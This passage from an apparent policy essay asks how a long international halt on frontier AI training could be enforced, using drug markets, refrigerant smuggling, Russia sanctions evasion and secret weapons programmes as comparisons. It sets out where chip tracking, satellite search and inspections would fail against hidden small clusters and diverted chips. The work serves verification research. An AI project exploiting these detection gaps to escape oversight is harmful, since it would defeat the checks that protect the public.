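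Falling demand doesn't seem to explain the whole drop in price, which was steepest in the 1980s, when consumption was growing. Caulkins and Reuter suggest several other reasons. Larger markets may have made distribution more efficient, and less violence among dealers would have reduced what they charged for physical danger. People leaving prison with few other job prospects could replace dealers the police had just arrested. Dealers may also misjudge their risks, so a longer sentence can take years to affect the price, if it does at all.

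Enforcement still has some effect. Cocaine costs far more than it would if legal, and Caulkins and Reuter credit the ban and a modest amount of policing with most of the difference. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the research and found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure beyond that level increases prices further. They caution that there are few studies and all have serious problems.

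Governments therefore shouldn't expect steadily longer prison sentences to contain smuggling during a twenty-year halt. Inspectors who count chips differ because they make chips harder to get and don't rely on frightening the seller.

### The trade in banned refrigerants

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a closer comparison in one respect, because a treaty restricted a product made in large factories. Refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam used to contain these gases, which destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries stopped most production in the mid-1990s, and the ban became worldwide in 2010.

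The European Union banned CFC production for most uses in 1995 and the United States in 1996, while developing countries could still make CFCs. Smuggling began almost at once. A Florida prosecutor soon ranked CFCs second only to cocaine by value among contraband passing through Miami, according to a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group. CFCs that cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico were worth $13 to $20 on the American black market, the Minnesota Daily reported. US officials estimated that smugglers had brought in 20 million pounds in a single year, while all seizures to that point totaled 1.5 million pounds.

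Customs pressure also changed where CFCs were smuggled. In January 1997, the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice* quoted the head of US Customs describing a "dramatic shift" away from Miami towards other borders. Two years later, The Christian Science Monitor article *Newest item on black market* still called CFC smuggling one of the hardest problems facing US customs officers.

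Much of the demand for black-market CFCs came from old equipment that couldn't use the replacement gases. That demand was bound to shrink as people scrapped their cars and refrigerators, so American enforcers mainly had to keep enforcing the ban until the old machines were gone.

The chemicals that replaced CFCs were later smuggled too. In 2015, the EU began to reduce the supply of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. EIA's *Illegal trade in refrigerants* dates the first reports of illegal HFCs to 2016. Prices peaked at 6 to 13 times their 2015 level around the time of a large supply cut in 2018.

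### CFC-11 from eastern China

The most serious known violation came after the worldwide ban, when emissions of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, began to rise in about 2013 after falling for years. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) combines frequent air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with computer models of how winds carry gases to estimate how much CFC-11 came from eastern China.

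That region caused much of the increase, but probably not all of it. The violation ended fairly soon after scientists reported the rise in 2018. Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline* says that by 2019 global emissions were close to their 2008–2012 average, and that about 60% of the decline came from eastern China. Some of the illegally produced gas is probably still in the foam of buildings and appliances, and will leak out over the coming decades.

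The case is encouraging because the treaty survived and emissions fell without a war or a long sanctions campaign. But illegal production had continued for about five years in a member country. The ozone layer can recover from five years of extra CFC-11. In a halt, a covert project could finish a large training run well within that time, and shutting the project down afterwards wouldn't make the model disappear. CFC-11 also escapes into air that scientists in other countries can sample, an advantage that chip inspectors lack.

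### Would a chip shortage last longer?

Drug markets recover partly because so many people can supply them. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that roughly a million Americans sell cocaine in a year, or about 3,300 in a metropolitan area of a million people. A police operation that arrests a few hundred sellers at once is considered large. In Afghanistan, more than two million people grew poppies or harvested opium in the mid-2000s.

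Advanced chips come from a handful of plants that nobody could rebuild in a workshop, so LSD is a better comparison than methamphetamine. LSD became scarce in the United States around 2001, and Caulkins and Reuter find it credible that this happened because a few key producers went to prison. If inspectors controlled every advanced chip plant, a shortage of new chips could last many years, and a four-month recovery like methamphetamine's would be very unlikely.

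However, drug users consume what they buy and need more within days or weeks, whereas a covert project that already has enough chips can keep using them for years, so a shortage of new ones does it little immediate harm. The drug evidence therefore overstates how hard it is to stop the flow of new chips, and is of little help in deciding how to deal with the hidden stock.

The size of the market when a halt begins also matters. Kleiman described how a growing market can overwhelm the police. If the trade grows tenfold and enforcement only fivefold, each dealer's risk falls by half. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that enforcement probably does more to stop a small market from growing than to shrink a large one, though they acknowledge there is little direct evidence. Chip smuggling was already a large business by 2025, so a halt would have missed the time when enforcement would have been easiest.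 But many of today's buyers are ordinary companies. If they left the market and the number of inspectors stayed the same, inspectors could give each remaining deal much more attention.

A trade with few buyers is easier to watch, but stopping only some of them may not be enough. If Prohibition cut drinking by a third, it presumably prevented a lot of illness. But a halt that stopped a third of forbidden training would still fail if one of the remaining projects built a superintelligence. Chips spread over many small buyers are much less dangerous than the same number in one project, so enforcers would need to know how many are missing and who is collecting them.

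### Substitutes for buyers and sellers

Substitutes can weaken or strengthen a black market, depending on who uses them. The refrigerants that replaced CFCs gave most buyers a legal alternative, which in the model makes demand more elastic. Substitutes for precursor chemicals instead help illegal drug producers. Midgette and Reuter (2024) list the wide choice of chemicals among the reasons synthetic drugs are harder to police than plant-based drugs.

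A covert AI project has substitutes of the second kind. It can use older chips if it can't get new ones, and better algorithms if it can't get enough of either. So limits on chips alone would probably become less effective over time, as controls on individual precursors did.

Permitted models would be a good enough legal alternative for most companies, but a government that wants a military advantage over its rivals can't get it from a model that those rivals also have. That government has no equivalent of the new refrigerants, and its demand won't disappear the way demand for CFCs did as old equipment wore out.

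The legal alternative would also change over a long halt. Under Plan A, permitted AI would keep improving, so most buyers would have less and less reason to deal with smugglers. Under the MIRI draft, permitted models would improve much more slowly, if at all. A company content with them in the first year might not be in the fifteenth, especially if it suspects a competitor is using something better.

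## What sanctions evasion shows about controls that last for years

A government that wants forbidden goods is in a stronger position than bootleggers and drug dealers, who have to hide from the police where their customers live. It runs its own police and customs service and can look for help abroad. Trade sanctions show how such a government adapts over several years. The best-documented recent case is Russia, which lost legal access to most Western electronics after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

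### How Russia found new suppliers

The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan share a list of 50 types of goods that the Russian arms industry needs, including processors, radio parts, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. Before the invasion, Russia bought more than half of these goods from the countries that later restricted them, as Risinger and Hilgenstock report in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026) for the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE).

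At first Russia lost suppliers even in countries that had imposed no sanctions. The Bank of Finland (2022) found that technology imports had fallen from nearly all the major exporters, including China, Malaysia, Vietnam and Mexico. Russia may have expected some of this. In *Working Around Sanctions*, a brief from the French research institute CEPII, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) point to a jump in imports of the targeted goods just before the invasion.

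The shock didn't last long. The first new supply routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions, according to *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024). The paper found that EU and British exports rose sharply to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia, and that exports of sanctioned goods rose by 20 to 45% more than those of other goods. About half of the abnormal trade never reached its declared destination.

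This much-discussed detour through Russia's neighbours replaced only about a tenth of the lost direct sales of sanctioned goods to Russia. China replaced much more, and its share of Russia's imports of the 50 listed goods rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. Chinese suppliers couldn't replace everything, though, and Hong Kong filled the gap for processors and some other chips. Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean that Russia was still getting Western chips indirectly.

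Sanctions themselves attract these new suppliers, because they leave customers short of goods and remove competitors, which lets companies elsewhere charge more. The political scientist Bryan Early uses the term "trade-based sanctions busters" for third countries whose trade with the target grows dramatically after others impose sanctions. In *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (2014), an essay for Cato Unbound, he describes firms flocking to whichever countries make this trade most profitable. His book, *Busted Sanctions*, distinguishes these countries from governments that send aid to the target. The trading countries are often allies of the United States, and Washington is reluctant to punish them.

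Governments then wrote rules against the new routes. In February 2023 the EU banned exporters from sending dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) across Russia to other countries, and in June it extended the ban to many industrial goods. The abnormal trade with Russia's three neighbours began to shrink, and trade in dual-use goods shrank somewhat faster. Chupilkin and colleagues also found less rerouting of products whose sellers usually depend on bank finance, so pressure on banks probably helped.

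More recent measures have had mixed results. In December 2023, President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, but the extra price that Russia paid China didn't immediately rise. *Illusion of Stability* (2026), from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, puts Russia's "parallel imports", which enter without the brand owner's permission, at $20.9 billion in January–November 2025, 45% less than a year earlier. That figure comes from a party to the war and covers much more than electronics, and the fall partly reflects tighter Russian regulation.

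Enforcers also have other crises to deal with. KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) credits governments with new measures against evasion this year. But the war in Iran disrupted energy supplies, which kept governments from taking much tougher action against Russian energy exports.

### Fewer goods at higher prices

The export controls are partly working. Russia gets fewer Western components than it wants and pays more for them, though Ukrainian investigators still regularly find these components in its weapons.

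*Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of Finland paper based on Russian customs records, found that direct imports of sanctioned goods fell by more than half. Total imports of those goods, including those that arrived by other routes, were still down 27% through 2023. Russian firms that had relied on them lost 14% of their output. The KSE figures show that imports of the 50 war-critical goods fell by more than half in value over an extended period, although Russia's need for them had grown.

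When prices rise, a fall in the value of imports understates the fall in their volume. If spending halves while prices rise by half, the buyer gets only a third as many goods. For this reason, the first edition of KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026) concluded that volumes had probably fallen further than values.

Emlinger and Lefebvre find a weaker effect. They calculate that suppliers in non-sanctioning countries fully replaced the lost imports for 73% of strategic products, and that Russia spent more on targeted goods than before. Part of the disagreement comes from counting product categories equally, so that a minor type of bearing counts as much as processors. The KSE figures may also exaggerate the fall, because they rely on reports from Russia's trading partners, some of which have reason to hide their exports. However, Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions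 on Russia*, compared both sides' records for five sensitive categories, including processors and transistors, and found that trade in all five fell between 2021 and 2024 on either measure.

Estimates of the extra price vary even more, mainly because they make different comparisons:

| Comparison | Extra price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| War-critical goods from China in 2025, against what China's other customers pay | About 300% | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
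| War-critical goods from all suppliers, against world prices, for most of the war | Less than 50% | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| Rise for strategic goods after February 2022 | 122% | Emlinger and Lefebvre |
| Rise for sanctioned goods from China, beyond the rise for other goods | 40–60% | Simola |

Sanctions don't account for all of the premium Russia pays China. Russia already paid one in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the same goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results depend heavily on method, but the case of machine tools is fairly clear. They are the only group on the list that Russia now imports more of than before, and because it has few alternatives, it pays Chinese suppliers about four times what other customers pay, a premium of about 300%.

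Quality has probably fallen too. Before the war, goods from the sanctioning countries cost 78% more on average than the same types of goods from elsewhere, which suggests they were better. In Russian surveys that Simola cites, companies often rate the replacements, especially Chinese ones, as worse than the originals.

### Do sanctions fade?

Most research on how the effects of sanctions change over time is about whether the target government gives in. *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2013) uses a statistical model of Iran to trace the effects of losing oil income. The loss creates pressure for democratic reform, but the effect is significant only in the first two years and reverses after six or seven, once the economy has adjusted.

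Most sanctions that succeed do so within two years. One possible explanation is that sanctions hurt most at the beginning. Later, the target has found other suppliers and moved workers and money into other industries, so it has less to gain by complying. Another is that governments willing to give in do so early, so the sanctions that last are mostly against governments that never would.

*Could Iranian sanctions work?*, a VoxEU column by the same researchers, concluded that sanctions on Iran shouldn't be expected to succeed in the long run. But Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, three years after the EU cut it off from the main international network for bank payments. That was later than the two-year pattern suggests, but well before the effect was due to reverse.

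Studies of trade, by contrast, suggest that the effect of sanctions grows with time. *From Imposition to Lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) examined complete trade sanctions affecting 795 pairs of countries from 1950 to 2019. It found that trade fell 58% below what it would probably have been without sanctions, and the effect appeared stronger five years after sanctions began than at the start. *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2021) had also found a growing effect.

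The 58% is a rough estimate, and its standard error implies a 95% range from about 19% to 78%. Nearly two fifths of the observations under sanctions come from one group of country pairs whose sanctions lasted 14 years, so the evidence on later years depends heavily on that group. The main estimates also leave out sanctions that lasted longer than 14 years, and a halt could easily last that long.

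Both findings can be true, because a target can adapt without resuming trade with the countries that sanctioned it. Kwon and colleagues measure only direct trade, so they would not count Russia's purchases from China as a recovery. Adaptation also doesn't necessarily repair the damage. *The Economic Effects of International Sanctions* finds that sanctions reduce economic growth mainly in their first years, and that target countries don't recover during the sanctions or immediately afterwards.

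The two kinds of evidence apply to different parts of a halt. Limits on chips are meant to keep goods from people who want them, and the trade studies suggest that such barriers can hold for a decade. But sanctions would also be a penalty for cheating. If they do the most harm in the first two years, a government that could endure those years might expect to hold out, which would lower S in the deterrence condition. A country that had already lived under sanctions would have even less to fear from more of them.

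### Would half the supply be enough?

An army uses up what it imports, so if Russia gets half as many components, it can build fewer missiles every month for as long as the war lasts. Ukraine benefits even though some components get through. Simola judges that the sanctions have harmed Russia, but not enough to stop the war.

A covert AI project needs to succeed only once. The 10^26 FLOP training run described earlier needs 32,000 H100s for three months, and the chips cost $1 billion if bought legally. Suppose that controls as effective as those on Russia halve the number of chips the project can get, quadruple the price of each, and leave it with chips that are half as fast. The project then pays $2 billion for a quarter of the computing power, and the run takes a year. Those controls would be a great success by the standards of trade sanctions, but they would delay the model by only nine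 months.

Better algorithms would also make up for the shortage. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, it offsets a three-quarters loss of computing power in about 15 months, or in almost four years if a research ban holds progress to 1.44x a year.

Of the three effects, the higher price matters least to a state that expects to gain tens of billions of dollars. Smaller volume and lower quality matter more because they slow the project, which gives inspectors more time to find it. If inspectors have a 12% chance of finding a project during a year-long run, they have about a 3% chance during a three-month run. A severe shortage could stop a project if its chips failed faster than it could replace them.

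Advanced chips may be harder to replace than most goods. In 2025, Chinese suppliers provided 95% of Russia's reported imports of static converters (devices that change one form of electric current into another). They did not match that success with processors, and the most advanced AI chips come from far fewer plants than ordinary processors.

### China's chip industry under export controls

A country that can't buy a product may learn to make it. Russia is a poor test of this, because it could usually buy from China. In an earlier study reported by bne IntelliNews, Simola found clear signs of successful domestic production in Russia in only six product categories, including alarms, thermostats and lead-acid batteries.

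China offers a better test, because the American controls of October 2022 covered chipmaking machines as well as AI chips. The Netherlands had already kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments added their own restrictions. That August, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, which the Chinese company SMIC had made with older machines. TSMC had begun mass production of such chips five years earlier.

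Making large numbers of AI chips proved harder. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year. Even if each chip had matched an H100, the total would be less than half of what Epoch AI estimates was smuggled into China that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Chinese output has had time to grow since.

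Critics say the controls helped Huawei. Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips when they could get them, so local chipmakers had few customers for their best products. The controls gave local chipmakers a guaranteed market, which brought them money and practice. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, though his company was losing sales because of them. The Chinese government also set up a new chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024.

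Defenders reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway and had set up its first large fund in 2014, eight years before the controls. They also argue that chipmakers learn by using the best machines, which Chinese companies can't buy. On this view, China would have made more and better chips without the controls.

The argument is hard to settle because nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls, and because the two kinds of restriction have opposing effects. A ban on chips makes domestic production more rewarding, while a ban on chipmaking machines makes it harder. The ban on machines seems to have had the larger effect so far, but that effect should shrink as Chinese engineers learn to build their own, while the incentive to become independent will last as long as the controls do. A policy that slows China for five years could therefore leave it with a complete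 chip industry of its own after twenty.

Home production could eventually supply far more chips than smuggling. Suppose a country secretly makes 5,000 H100-equivalents in the first year of a halt and increases its output by 30% a year. It would make about 53,000 in the tenth year and about 213,000 over the decade. Smuggling in 5,000 a year would supply 50,000 over the same period.

A halt would also make it easier for Chinese chipmakers to catch up. Under today's controls, they have to compete with new Nvidia chips every year. The MIRI draft's ban on chip research would remove that pressure, and a cheat would only need chips good enough to train a forbidden model, which could be done with a larger number of older chips. But with inspectors in Chinese chip plants, a cheat would have to divert chips without the inspectors noticing or build a secret plant with its own supply of machines and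 chemicals.

### If the United States and China both joined

Emlinger and Lefebvre argue that sanctions imposed by only some countries can't reasonably aim to cut off the target's imports, except for a few especially sensitive products. Russia found a supplier because China, the world's largest manufacturer, stayed outside the coalition. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that European governments have been reluctant to impose major sanctions on China because they fear economic retaliation.

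If both powers enforced a halt, a third country would have much less protection and less to sell. Chinese factories can supply Russia with their own bearings and machine tools, but if every advanced chip plant were under inspection, a middleman could pass on only chips diverted from those plants or from existing data centres. Chinese companies profit from selling to Russia without putting China at risk. Selling chips to a covert superintelligence project would be different, at least if Beijing believed the project threatened China too.

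Cooperation between rival powers has made a large difference to past sanctions. Van Bergeijk (2019) describes the 1990 UN sanctions on Iraq as almost watertight and notes that governments imposed them in four days, which was possible because the Cold War had ended. By contrast, Early recounts that the United States had sanctioned Iran since 1979 but won broad international support for isolating it only decades later. Even the sanctions on Iraq weakened over time, and the Iraqi government sold smuggled oil through neighbouring countries for years.

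But in a joint halt, unlike under the sanctions on Iraq, the two leading members would be both the main enforcers and the main suspects, and neither would need a middleman to hide its own chips. Evidence from sanctions is therefore a better guide to how outsiders and smugglers would behave than to how those two members would.

It also gives some idea of what would happen if one of them left. The halt would become sanctions by one bloc. Russia's new routes opened within four months, much less than the twelve-month notice period in the MIRI draft. If China left, the damage would depend largely on how many advanced chips it could make by then without foreign help.

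## The chance of catching a secret project

The deterrence condition uses the total chance of catching a project before it succeeds. Enforcers have some chance of finding a hidden project each year, so the total depends on how long the project has to stay hidden as well as on how well they search.

### How yearly chances add up

If enforcers have a chance q of finding a project in any one year, and the project runs for n years, the chance that they find it before it finishes is

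1 − (1 − q)^n

If a secret project has a 10% chance of being caught each year, it has a 57% chance of being caught within eight years but only a 19% chance within two. For the two-year chance to reach 57%, the yearly chance would have to be 34%. The last column of the table assumes that confirming the discovery, agreeing on a response and stopping the project then take another year.

| Project length | Caught, at 10% a year | Yearly chance needed to catch 57% | Stopped in time, at 10% a year |
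|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 57% | 10% | 52% |
| 4 years | 34% | 19% | 27% |
| 2 years | 19% | 34% | 10% |
| 1 year | 10% | 57% | 0% |

A slow response only slightly lowers the odds of stopping an eight-year secret project, but it nearly halves the odds of stopping a two-year one. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) writes that a detection system "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

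As algorithms improve, training takes less compute, which shortens the time available for detection. Suppose a training effort would take eight years on a fixed number of hidden chips at the start of a halt. If a research ban holds algorithmic progress to 1.44x a year, the same effort would take two years when started 3.8 years into the halt. At 3x a year, it would take two years when started after 15 months. A real project also has to gather chips, recruit people and run experiments, which may not speed up as much. A cheater could also use the efficiency gains to make the project smaller instead of shorter, which would lower the yearly chance of detection.

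The formula assumes that every project is equally easy to find, so it overstates how many projects enforcers will find. Suppose half of all projects have an 18% chance of discovery each year and the other half, which are better hidden, have a 2% chance. The average is still 10%, but after eight years enforcers have found only 47% of all projects. They find the poorly hidden ones early, and those that remain are mostly well hidden. Several years without a discovery could therefore mean that nobody is cheating, or that only well-hidden projects remain.

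### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many buildings. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the response time limits how far the chip can be from each server. But each chip would need to hold a secret key that even the government controlling the chip couldn't extract.

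The hardest part is the initial count of existing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. By the paper's estimate, enforcers could trace all but roughly a million of the remaining 4.5 million. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, it thinks the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million.

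The count of AI chips should become more accurate for a while. Enforcers can record new chips at the factory, so as old chips wear out, a growing share of those still working will have a complete history. But records go out of date as owners close down, merge or sell their equipment, and inspectors have to check that chips written off as broken no longer work. If chips are missing from the count in the fifteenth year, inspectors may not be able to tell whether they were stolen or whether someone made a clerical error in the second year.

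Monitoring of registered chips should also improve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do it. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these last three fairly soon, but cheats could probably get around the equipment until engineers have made substantial progress on it.

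In the meantime, inspectors can rely on physical access. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. Each group could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join others in a large training run. If inspectors still can't tell what a group is doing, they can insist that the owner switch it off.

To search for a secret data centre, inspectors need access to places that a government hasn't declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. But no member has ever used this power, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation, and if inspectors find nothing, the next demand will be harder to make.

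Inspections also reveal secrets that have nothing to do with cheating. An inspector who checks a data centre's workload may learn which sites serve the military and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. Daley expects a vicious circle in which governments that fear spying hand over less data, their rivals grow more suspicious and demand more access, and the fear of spying increases. Better analysis software would make this worse, because a program that can find a forbidden training run in the records can also find other secrets in them.

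No technical standard determines how much inspection is enough. In 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check for secret nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspecting. If an AI halt lasted for decades, countries would have the same argument each time a new government took office.

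### What satellites and power records can find

Searches for hidden buildings work best when the buildings are large. *How to Catch a GPU* compares three sizes:

| Chips, in H100-equivalents | Power use | Visible from outside | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | One of an estimated 335–1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, a factory or a cryptocurrency mine |
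| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | One of several thousand data centres, or an ordinary commercial building |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, as it fits in a 12-metre container | One of millions of commercial electricity customers |

The estimate in the first row is probably too low. In a small test, one program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do much better. But these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if somebody is, enforcers can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

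Early in a halt, the three-month run of 10^26 FLOP from earlier examples needs 32,000 H100s. These would draw about 32 MW, so satellites should have a good chance of finding them. With the research ban, the same run needs fewer than 10,000 chips after 3.2 years and fewer than 1,000 after 9.5 years. Without the ban, the number of chips needed falls below those levels after about 13 months and just over three years. A cheat could also start with 10,000 chips and run them for 290 days, but enforcers would then have three times as long to find the project by other means.

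Searching for smaller sites also produces more false alarms, because there are more sites to check. If a search wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, it produces ten false alarms among 1,000 large sites, and inspectors could visit them all. With two million small sites, it produces 20,000 false alarms, and inspectors might have to work through them to find a single covert project.

Satellite images will probably get sharper and more frequent, and analysts will have a growing archive to check when a building appeared. This helps mostly with large sites, because satellites and aircraft can observe only the outside of a building, and a small cluster doesn't change the outside much.

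### Informants, spies and monitoring researchers

The people working on a secret project may be easier to find than its chips. Scher compares 28 ways of checking that nobody is doing banned research, and judges that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective against covert projects. Governments could offer informants money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

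A secret project is more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. If each insider independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing the project in a given year, a project with 500 insiders has a 39% chance of exposure each year, and one with 50 has a 5% chance. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how loyal the accomplices are.

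A long halt could make leaks more likely, because there is more time for people to leave a project, fall out with their bosses or see their government replaced, and former insiders can still talk. But if AI systems take over research, a project will need fewer people who could leak. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

Enforcers could also watch the people most able to do forbidden research. Scher suggests interviews, international search warrants and sting operations that offer researchers work on a fake covert project. The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests, although scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

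Catching small experiments would be much harder. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. Half of the innovations in Barnett's study came from clusters of about that size. Experiments large enough to show whether an idea works at scale would be easier to detect.

A list of AI experts made in the first year would also grow less useful as some of them retired and students who had never worked at an AI company learned from old papers. Enforcers would lose some familiar clues too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and guessed that the United States was building a bomb. In a halt, legal publication of the banned research would stop everywhere, so enforcers couldn't detect a secret project from a lack of published papers.

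### Losing track of what a hidden project could do

Today, anyone can estimate what a few thousand chips can achieve by looking at what companies do with them. During a halt, that knowledge would go out of date. A MIRI researcher discusses the objection that enforcers would be "flying blind" about covert projects, and expects the uncertainty to grow if a halt lasts for years or decades.

Uncertainty about how much work a hidden chip can do could grow very quickly. Suppose enforcers believe that a covert project's methods improve by between 1.2x and 3x a year. After five years, each hidden chip could do the work of 2.5 to 243 chips at the start of the halt. After ten years, the range is 6 to 59,000. With a range that wide, enforcers can't tell whether to look for a large facility or a very small one.

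One proposed answer is a closely supervised "shadow" project, which would get only as many chips as a covert project might have and try to find out what can be done with them. The MIRI researcher has mixed feelings about this idea. It resembles hiring friendly hackers to test a company's security, but the enforcers could end up building what they are trying to prevent. It would also teach forbidden methods to a new group of people, any of whom might later leak them or join a covert project.

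Without a shadow project, enforcers could test permitted models for improvements that nobody can explain. These tests might reveal forbidden methods that had leaked into legal products, but not a model that its owner kept secret.

### Seven secret weapons efforts

The table covers seven forbidden weapons programmes that governments in six countries have hidden. Several starting dates are approximate, and intelligence agencies sometimes knew about a programme before the public did.

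| Programme | Secret work began | Exposed | How | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | A senior scientist defected | No, the weapons already existed |
| Iraq, nuclear | 1981 | 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War | Yes, but only because of the war |
| Iran, uranium enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group named the sites | Yes, before large-scale enrichment |
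| Libya, uranium enrichment | 1995 | 2003 | Western intelligence on its suppliers | Yes |
| Syria, reactor | 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence | Yes, shortly before the reactor could run |
| North Korea, plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | Inspectors' samples contradicted its declaration | Only for a while |
| North Korea, uranium enrichment | 1997 | 2002 | American intelligence | No |

The Soviet case is the most discouraging. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon expanded its programme behind a network of supposedly civilian laboratories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

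Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet programme. If even 10,000 of them had each had a 0.1% annual chance of exposing it, it would almost certainly have come out within a year. But most of them knew only their own part of the work, and they couldn't easily leave the country or reach a free press. Having many insiders is therefore a much weaker safeguard in a closed state than this calculation implies.

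Inspectors can miss a secret project if they visit only the sites a government declares. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, was visiting Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a large secret programme elsewhere. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access in countries that accept it.

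Inspectors caught North Korea early enough for other countries to respond, but this didn't stop it from building a bomb. They found in 1992 that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted, and a deal froze the plutonium programme in 1994. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the country tested its first bomb in 2006.

Spies, defectors and political opponents exposed five of the seven efforts, which supports Scher's view of what works best. Routine inspection exposed only one. The seven stayed hidden for a total of about 65 years, or nine years each on average, so the chance of discovery was about 11% a year. That estimate is very rough because there are so few cases, but it is close to the 10% in the first table.

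It is probably also too high, because nobody can count the programmes that were never discovered. If just two more had stayed hidden for 20 years each, the yearly chance would fall to about 7%. South Africa shows how much can stay out of sight. Other governments suspected that it was working on a bomb, but the world learned that it had built six only when its president announced in 1993 that it had already dismantled them. (South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after doing so, which is why it isn't in the table.)

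A nine-year detection time was short enough in several of these cases because making material for a bomb is slow. At a detection rate of 11% a year, enforcers would have only about a 9% chance of finding a covert AI project during the 290-day training run described above.

### The many states that didn't cheat

Secret nuclear weapons programmes are rare, though they get most of the attention. More than 180 countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and nearly all seem to have kept the promise. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count about ten technologically advanced treaty members that know how to produce the material for a bomb and haven't made one.

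The treaty's inspections have a good record at the sites they cover. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), no country has tried to take enough material for a bomb out of a site that the IAEA monitors under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Iraq and Yugoslavia made plans to do so but did not carry them out. The paper also cites an assessment that intelligence services would probably notice another state building any significant undeclared nuclear facility.

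It is hard to say how much of this good behaviour comes from fear of detection. Many countries never wanted a bomb or couldn't have afforded one, and others relied on an ally's. Countries that joined a halt would give up more, since AI has commercial uses that bombs don't. Still, the record suggests that if inspectors monitor registered data centres well, cheats will mostly build elsewhere. Enforcers would then need to put much of their effort into looking for undeclared sites.

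### A race between hiding and finding

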